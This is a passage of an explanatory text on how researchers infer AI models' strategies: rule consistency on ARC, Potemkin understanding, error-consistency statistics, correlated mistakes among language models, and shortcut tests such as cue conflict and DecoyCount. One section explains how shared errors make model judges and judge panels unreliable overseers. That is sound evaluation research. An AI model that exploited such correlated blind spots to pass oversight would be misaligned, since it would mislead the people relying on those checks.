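Models seem to know ARC's digits well. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These labels match ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In a preliminary test on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as & and @, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79% to 65%. The drop could mean that GPT-5.2 had been using the digits as quantities, or just that it had more practice with grids of digits.

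### The same model on another run

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the problems three times, as text and without Python. The overall results hardly changed from run to run, but a model's rule for a given problem got the same label all three times in only 54 to 56% of cases.

Over the three runs, 60% of o3's rules were intended, 32% were unintended and 8% were incorrect. If o3 had picked the kind of rule at random with these probabilities in each run, all three runs would have given the same kind on about 25% of the problems. They did so on 54%, so the kind of rule o3 found depended partly on the problem and partly on the run.

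Two runs of o3 on the same problem got different labels 32% of the time. Inconsistent labelling could account for part of this, but probably not all of it, because two annotators reading the same rule gave it different labels only about 15% of the time.

o3 is therefore better described as tending to use intended rules than as having a fixed strategy for a given puzzle. A single run can also understate what a model can do. o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the 480 problems in the main text test, but for 86% of them in at least one of its text tests with different settings.

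### Potemkin understanding

A model that states a rule correctly may still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. They named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

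Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so a few questions are enough to reveal it. To put this formally, let an *interpretation* f be a function that marks each possible example or definition of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A model has *Potemkin understanding* if

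f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

A model can pass a test that no person could pass without understanding the concept, and still not understand it. An exam designed for people measures a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still gave wrong answers to about 28% of questions asking whether something was an example of it. They also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and about as often when asked to edit one. The published error rate for recognizing examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 1.

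A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. The objection is serious because the study's argument depends on a correct definition being good evidence of understanding in people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and the models' later answers improved only modestly. But without human results, we can't tell how unusual the models' failures were.

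The researchers also asked whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. They had each model produce an example or a non-example, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, too often to have been following one stable rule, even a wrong one. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

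### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC. Their benchmark, published in September, asks a model to use each puzzle's rule in five ways:

- **Definition:** write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
- **Classification:** judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, with all five judgements correct.
- **Generation:** make up a new pair that follows the rule.
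- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- **Inversion:** given an output grid, find an input grid that would produce it.

Other programs, written for each puzzle, generate new examples and check the answers. The researchers tested five models on 400 public ARC puzzles and 50 new ones. They ran each test twice, mostly with low reasoning effort. In the table, "all five" is the percentage of puzzles on which a model passed every use of the rule. "If unrelated" is what that percentage would be if failures on different uses were independent.

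| Model | Standard accuracy | All five | If unrelated | Standard accuracy, new puzzles | All five, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

On the public puzzles, the models scored 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five uses. The ranking changed too. Gemini and Claude were almost equal on standard accuracy but 21 points apart on the stricter measure. Kimi had the lowest standard accuracy, yet it passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

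Kimi's results suggest that the standard test underrated it. The test requires one correct grid per puzzle, which Kimi produced for 63.4% of the puzzles. It wrote correct programs for slightly more, 64.5%. A program has to work on many grids, so Kimi may have found some rules that it couldn't apply reliably when producing a grid directly.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a model equally good at all five. If it passes each test on 90% of puzzles and its failures are unrelated, it will pass all five on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of puzzles. If all its failures fall on the same puzzles, it will pass all five on 90%.

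The "if unrelated" column shows the product of each model's five success rates, which Beger, Yi and Mitchell call the independence baseline. For Gemini, this is 79.2% × 75.9% × 88.0% × 85.8% × 88.2%, or 40.0%. Gemini passed 58.2%, and every other model also scored above its baseline, because a model that fails one use of a hard puzzle's rule is likely to fail others too. The drop is smaller than it would be if the failures were unrelated, so its size isn't evidence of any special inconsistency.

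Classification, Gemini's weakest use, accounts for 13 points of its 31-point drop from standard accuracy. Gemini passed classification on 75.9% of puzzles, so it could not have passed all five uses on more than that. The other 18 points come from failing different uses on different puzzles.

Because testing one use five times would also reveal failures, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and retested it ten times per puzzle. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant, but it shrinks to 15.0% against 14.4% when generation is left out. So most of the extra failures on these puzzles would have appeared with repeated testing of any kind.

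Better evidence of Potemkin understanding comes from the cases where a model wrote a program that worked on all of a puzzle's original examples. In these cases, across the five models, the models still got 7% of the individual classifications wrong, along with 16% of the generated pairs and 10% of the inversions. On the new puzzles, the corresponding failure rates were 19%, 40% and 30%, though these are based on far fewer cases.

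Beger, Yi and Mitchell stress that when a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. They conclude that the models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But this figure was bound to be low, because a wrong answer will usually disagree with a correct program.

A simpler possible explanation for the contradictions is that the model found a different rule the second time, as o3 often did on ConceptARC. Each request started a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles passed in both. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the model its own program and then asking for the other four uses.

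### The new puzzles

The researchers wrote the 50 new puzzles because models may have trained on the public ones. No model passed all five uses on more than 8% of the new puzzles. The models' standard accuracy also fell, to between 17% and 64%, so these puzzles must have been harder, less familiar or both. With so few puzzles, the ranking of the models isn't reliable. For example, the 95% interval for Claude's 8% runs from about 4% to 15%.

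On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong grids that people had produced or designed, but far fewer of those that a program had made by pairing an input with the wrong output. Human mistakes often follow a rule close to the right one, so they are good for testing whether a model has found the intended rule.

Nobody knows how people would do on all five uses. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one team member other than its author could solve it, which shows only that the standard version can be solved. Many people who can solve an ARC puzzle couldn't write a program for it, but that wouldn't mean they had missed the rule.

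### Which rule counts as correct?

Beger and colleagues say they don't consider an unintended rule incorrect if it fits all the demonstrations. They think non-human patterns can even be an advantage in some scientific work, such as the study of proteins. But they claim that these rules don't show the humanlike abstraction that ARC was designed to measure.

Whether an unintended rule is worse in practice depends on the grids the model applies it to. In one puzzle about stacks of overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works for the demonstrations and for all three of the puzzle's test grids, so accuracy on that puzzle couldn't show that the model had used a different rule. The rule would fail on a stack in which the bottom shape was mostly visible and another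 shape was full of gaps.

A few demonstrations cannot rule out every alternative to the intended rule. ARC's designers rely on solvers to prefer simple rules about objects, numbers and shapes, but what seems simple depends on the solver. A system that receives colours as digits can sort by colour number with one short instruction, but a person looking at a picture would be unlikely to think of that rule.

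The people who write the tests face the same difficulty. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three squares wide, and the position of a grey square in each row determines the row's new colour. One set of test programs keeps that width, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions, a rule that fits the demonstrations equally well. Beger, Yi and Mitchell used the narrower kind of test, and the models' programs were right for 57 to 79% of the public puzzles. Accuracy fell to about 3% when the researchers used the broader kind.

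## What do a model's mistakes show that its score does not?

A score counts a model's mistakes but doesn't show which items it got wrong. Models that work in the same way should tend to fail on the same items, so researchers compare two models' results item by item to look for differences in strategy. They need only a list of what each model got right and wrong, not a stated rule or a fitted formula. Different mistakes are evidence of different strategies, but shared mistakes are harder to interpret because they can come from a shared strategy or from shared training data, errors in the answer key or a wrong option that looks right.

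### Error consistency

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree a lot by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of items and both wrong on about 1%. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, the statistic used in the ARC study to measure agreement between annotators. They applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong, and called the result *error consistency*.

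Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' accuracies. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so the agreement to expect by chance is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which the models were both right or both wrong. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most it could be:

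κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 items. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. What they actually share can vary widely:

| Misses in common | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 68% | 0 |
| 16 | 76 | 8 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Both models have 80% accuracy in every row. Four shared misses is the number expected if their errors were unrelated, while sixteen means they miss mostly the same items.

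### People and image networks

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with 16 convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had 0.080. On line drawings, κ between networks and people was also near zero. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks made mistakes more like people's.

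The networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs differed. The clearest case was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections inspired by the brain. Its designers had called it the best current model of the primate brain's object-recognition pathway. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so it made largely the same mistakes as an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

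Later networks became far more accurate on distorted pictures. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 146 children and found that some newer networks matched or beat people's accuracy. But even the youngest children, aged four to six, recognised objects mainly by shape, as adults do, while the networks relied more on texture.

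Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies, by which they mean algorithms. Similar errors aren't sufficient because different algorithms can give identical answers, as Quicksort and Mergesort do when they sort the same list.

Two models that share a strategy can still make different errors if the strategy isn't what causes them. For example, if a model adds correctly but gets a random one in fifty sums wrong, two copies of it would have a κ of about zero, although they work identically. Running the same model twice shows how much of its error pattern repeats, and therefore how high a κ another model could reasonably reach with it.

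Some models repeat the same errors too often for random slips to explain. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which graduate students asked a model each question 50 times. For 28% of a set of hard science questions, every student who tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got the same wrong answer at least 40 times out of 50.

### Unequal accuracies and too few trials

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, gave κ a more concrete meaning. If the second model copies the first model's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy, κ equals the fraction copied. In the example above, a model that copies 75% of the time repeats 15 of the other's 20 misses. It answers the other five items independently and gets 20% of them wrong, which is one item, so the two models share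 16 misses.

If the accuracies differ, κ is the fraction copied multiplied by a factor f. For right and wrong answers, with p₁ the accuracy of the model that the other copies, this factor works out as

f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If one model misses 10 of 100 items and the other misses 40, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 30 items. κ is then at most 0.29, which it reaches when the better model's 10 misses are all among the other's 40. If only one model is perfect, κ is zero because the observed and expected agreement both equal the other model's accuracy. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

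This affects comparisons between people and machines. People tend to be similarly accurate, while a network may be much more or less accurate, so two people can reach a higher κ than a person and a network can. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. When p₁ = 0.5, f is 1 for any value of p₂, and κ again equals the fraction copied.

The other problem is that κ is affected by chance. Earlier studies usually reported it without a margin of error, but Klein and colleagues calculate one by resampling. If there are 100 items, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's two results together. It calculates κ for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In the example, the κ of 0.75 would have an interval of about 0.6 to 0.9, and the κ of 0 would have one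 of about −0.2 to 0.2.

Even with 400 trials, the interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a large 2021 study by Geirhos and others. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When accuracy is very high and trials are few, some resamples contain no mistakes by one of the two being compared. Those resamples give a value of zero, which pulls the estimate down.

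They then resampled the 2021 study, which had compared 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of distorted picture. People were still more consistent with one another than with the networks. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could be due to chance. The broad order was more reliable, since a typical resample kept about 94% of pairs of networks in their original order. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely networks resemble the brain, any of the top ten networks for consistency with people could have ranked second for that consistency.

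### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. That loses information on multiple-choice tests, where a strategy may lead to one particular wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure for language models that counts only identical answers as agreement.

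CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, rather than only its top choice. For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. If m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, the expected agreement on four-option questions is

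c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / 3.

The calculation divides by 3 because two unrelated models that are both wrong would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The rest is the same as for κ.

If the two models with sixteen misses in common are always certain of their answers, their CAPA is 0.77 when they choose the same wrong option on all sixteen and 0.31 when they choose different wrong options each time. Their error consistency is 0.75 in both cases.

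Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical models score below 1 unless they are certain of their answers. If a model splits its probability evenly between two options, for example, two copies of it would pick the same one only half the time. A low CAPA can therefore reflect the models' uncertainty as well as differences between them.

### Why do more accurate models share more mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the two answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

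Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even after accounting for company and design. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models using CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap. They compared only models from different developers.

The most extreme case in Kim and colleagues' data was a pair of models from Google and Writer, another AI company. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement this close suggests a shared origin rather than two developers' models arriving at similar strategies independently.

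Errors in the answer key could make models' mistakes look more alike as their scores rise, even if their strategies do not converge. Suppose that 5 of 100 four-option questions have a wrong key, that two models both give the true answer to these five, and that their other mistakes are unrelated. If each model scores 60%, 5 of its 40 apparent mistakes come from the key, and κ is 0.08. If each scores 90%, 5 of its 10 do, and κ is 0.47. Among the questions that both models are marked wrong on, the share where they give the same answer rises from 52% to 97%.

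Such errors are common enough to matter. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Eight leading models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the flawed questions after the researchers fixed the question or its answer. A second test isn't always an independent check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a popular general-knowledge test, reappear in later tests built from it. Goel and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to measure similarity.

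Bad answer keys don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models making rough numerical estimates tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions hardly changed the models' errors. But small models make many mistakes of their own, so by the arithmetic above, a bad key would matter less for them than for leading models.

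Question difficulty is another possible cause, since unrelated models will share mistakes if some questions are hard for all models. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend.

Models can also choose the same wrong option for different reasons. On a test of Colombian law described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. One model might choose it because of a common misconception in its training text, and another because the option resembles the wording of the question. The position of an option can matter too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors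 was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Predicting which models will fail together

If shared mistakes come partly from the way models produce answers, similarities in their ordinary writing might predict them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this in September with 38 models. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare them. Two texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

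[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

An answer's length and the characters it uses also affect this distance, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each answer shuffled. They kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled texts couldn't predict.

They then gave the models ten standard tests. To correct for attractive wrong options, they compared each pair's shared wrong answers with those predicted from the other 36 models' mistakes on the same questions. This correction also removes any mistake that nearly all models make for the same reason, so the comparison could not detect a strategy common to every model.

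Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and for differences in what the texts meant. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so the writing measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation weakened to −0.13 and −0.11 with better measures of meaning. Tieman and Markou don't claim to have recovered the models' internal computation, and they note that prompts and sampling settings could contribute to the differences in writing.

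The measure was of some practical use in choosing models for a majority vote. Groups of five models chosen because they wrote differently from one another gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally accurate groups. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

### Models that judge or train other models

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, but shared mistakes make these marks unreliable. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and marks another model's answer as right whenever it matches the judge's own. A model that also answers 80 correctly gets a mark of 92% if it shares 16 of its 20 mistakes with the judge and chooses the same wrong options. An equally accurate model whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's gets about 65%.

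Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across the judges, the marks a model received had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the judge. Much of this was due to accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. Sharing mistakes with similar models would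 be enough to produce this pattern, even if the judges didn't recognise or prefer those models.

Differences between models' mistakes can help in training. Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average score rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the 79.2% of their smaller teachers. They improved more when their mistakes had differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A likely reason is that a teacher with different mistakes can provide information the larger model lacks. To check this, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got right but that the larger model still missed after training on correct answers. When trained on the teacher's answers instead, the larger model got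 42% of these questions right.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' mistakes have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Having the judges reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike.

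This study counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, even though some sentences are open to more than one reading. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes as the panel of models. This comparison is less convincing because it simulates each human panel by drawing labels at random from all the annotators, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

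Comparing models two at a time can't show how often a whole group will fail together. Suppose three models each miss 50 of 100 items, and every pair has 25 misses in common, so κ is zero for each pair. All three might miss the same 25 items, with exactly one model missing each of the other 75. But the same pairwise results are possible if the three never fail together, with exactly two models missing each of 75 items and none missing the other 25. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on pairs predicted 2.3%. Multiple-choice questions can hide such failures, because with enough models, one is likely to guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them.

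Choosing a judge from a different developer is a common precaution, but it may do little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and these mistakes have a correlation of r, the answer is

e₁e₂ + r × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)].

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions when their mistakes are unrelated and on 2.9% when the correlation between their mistakes, r, is 0.36. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces the shared error rate to 2.2%, but keeping r at 0.36 and halving the better model's error rate reduces it to 1.9%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models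 from different families instead of the same one reduced the rate at which both accepted false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, because one of the claims is false. On the models' written answers, corrected for their tendency to say yes, this check caught 30 to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer without a key.

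## How do altered test items show what a model relies on?

Comparing mistakes can show that two models work differently, but it doesn't show what either relies on. To find out, researchers alter ordinary test items so that two candidate strategies lead to different answers, while keeping everything else the same.

A test might include the problem "Ann has 5 apples and buys 4 more. How many apples does she have?" A model that works out what the question asks will answer 9, but so will a model that adds up every number. If the problem also mentions that Ann has 3 pears, a model that adds up every number will answer 12 instead of 9. An answer of 12 is much better evidence for this strategy than a wrong answer such as 10, which adding every number would not give.

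Adding every number is a shortcut. Models pick up shortcuts, which researchers call *shortcut learning*, because training strengthens whatever produces right answers on the training examples. If every number in those examples needs adding, the shortcut gives the same answers as the intended rule.

### Shape against texture

In the best-known experiment with altered items, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with *conflicting cues*, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network that relies on shape should classify this image as a cat, and one that relies on texture should classify it as an elephant.

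The researchers made 1,280 such images, using only objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly when shown separately. They told the human participants that there was no right answer. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 96% of the time, ResNet-50's 22%, and the other three networks' 17 to 43%.

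The likely cause was shortcut learning. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and texture is enough to classify many of them. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy when trained and tested on these images, which confirms that little useful texture remained. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, so its design had not forced it to rely on texture.

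Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the shape percentage calculated from conflict images ignores every answer that matches neither cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape percentage as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

The list of permitted answers also affects the results. When convolutional networks could use every label they knew, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With a short list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%, which raised the shape's share of these answers from 16% to 40%. In a study with 88 participants, people agreed much less about the textures they saw than about the shapes, so they may have favoured shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture.

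Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. Their main objection is that the experiment measured *preference*, meaning which cue a network follows when the two conflict, and not *reliance*, meaning how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary pictures.

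Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by removing one kind of information at a time. They used a filter to smooth away texture while mostly keeping outlines, and they broke up local shapes by shuffling the squares of a 6-by-6 grid. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing but only 28% after shuffling, while people kept 76% after shuffling. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Training also made a large difference, since a ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62% after shuffling.

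But the larger drop might only mean that shuffling does more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They described every picture with the same fixed set of measurements, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

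damage = 1 − J for altered pictures / J for original pictures.

If an alteration halves J, for example, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape. BayesBench also used blur, to make images less reliable. When blur and warping did similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This suggests that the networks relied more on texture than on shape after all.

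The reversal is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with warping as well as matching the damage. Four of the five networks already did worse with blur at the settings used in a pilot study, before the researchers matched the damage. The switch to warping may therefore explain more of the reversal than the matching does. Blur also weakens outlines, so it doesn't remove only texture.

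The original finding, that standard networks name the texture more often than the shape, still holds for the original images. Researchers have not settled which cue the networks need more in ordinary photographs, because the answer depends on how each cue is removed.

### Planted wrong answers

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what a model did instead of the intended task. To find out, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, ask models to count objects in 1,586 pictures. Each picture has at least one *decoy*, a wrong number they predict a model will give if it relies on a particular habit. One picture shows six bottles in packaging printed with "24", so a model that reads the number instead of counting will answer 24. In a picture with a mirror, a model that counts reflections will give too high a number.

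The decoys cover seven habits, including counting lookalikes, counting packs instead of single items, and giving the usual number for a familiar arrangement. The researchers recorded the decoys before showing any model the pictures, so they couldn't invent a habit afterwards to explain a mistake. Each question also has a second version that warns of the trap without giving the answer, such as "Do not count mirrored objects."

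| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with cue | Gave a decoy, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 38.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1% | 32.9% | 55.2% |

Without a cue, every model except GPT-6 Astra gave a decoy more often than the right answer. Astra gained 22 points from the cues, so it could count correctly in many pictures it had gotten wrong without them.

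Accuracy and decoy rate rank the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same accuracy, but Fable gave decoy answers more often overall, though Gemini gave them more often on some kinds of item. When a familiar arrangement suggested the wrong number, Fable gave the decoy 74% of the time and Gemini 40%. When reflections or images of an object could lead to double counting, Gemini gave the decoy 68% of the time and Fable 40%.

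More capable models don't necessarily avoid the decoys. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen3.5 models, accuracy rose from 14% to 19%, but the rate of decoy answers, which are the predicted mistakes, also rose from 44% to 51%.

A cue might help just by prompting more careful counting, so Zhang and colleagues tested two other instructions. Telling Astra to count carefully raised its accuracy by 3 points, and warning it about a different kind of trap raised it by 2. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from naming the right trap. Printed numbers were a partial exception, because almost any instruction about counting made the models less likely to copy them. In crowded scenes, where a model might estimate instead of counting, even the right cue added less than 2 points on average, so the models probably had trouble seeing or counting the objects.

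The cue may also clear up an ambiguous question. "How many apples are there?" leaves open whether a reflected apple counts. Changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by almost 7 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore put each count into a realistic situation, such as giving every friend two CDs, which makes it clear that reflected CDs don't count. Depending on the trap, this corrected only 12 to 33% of the wrong answers. But the new questions also needed extra arithmetic, and the models got many of them wrong even when they had counted correctly in the simple version, so the check probably underestimates how much a clearer question would help.

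The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the pictures. They kept a picture only if three other models had all miscounted it and at least one of the three had given a decoy answer. Astra scored 84% on CountQA, a more ordinary counting test. Because of this selection, decoy rates should also be lower on everyday pictures.

### Irrelevant additions

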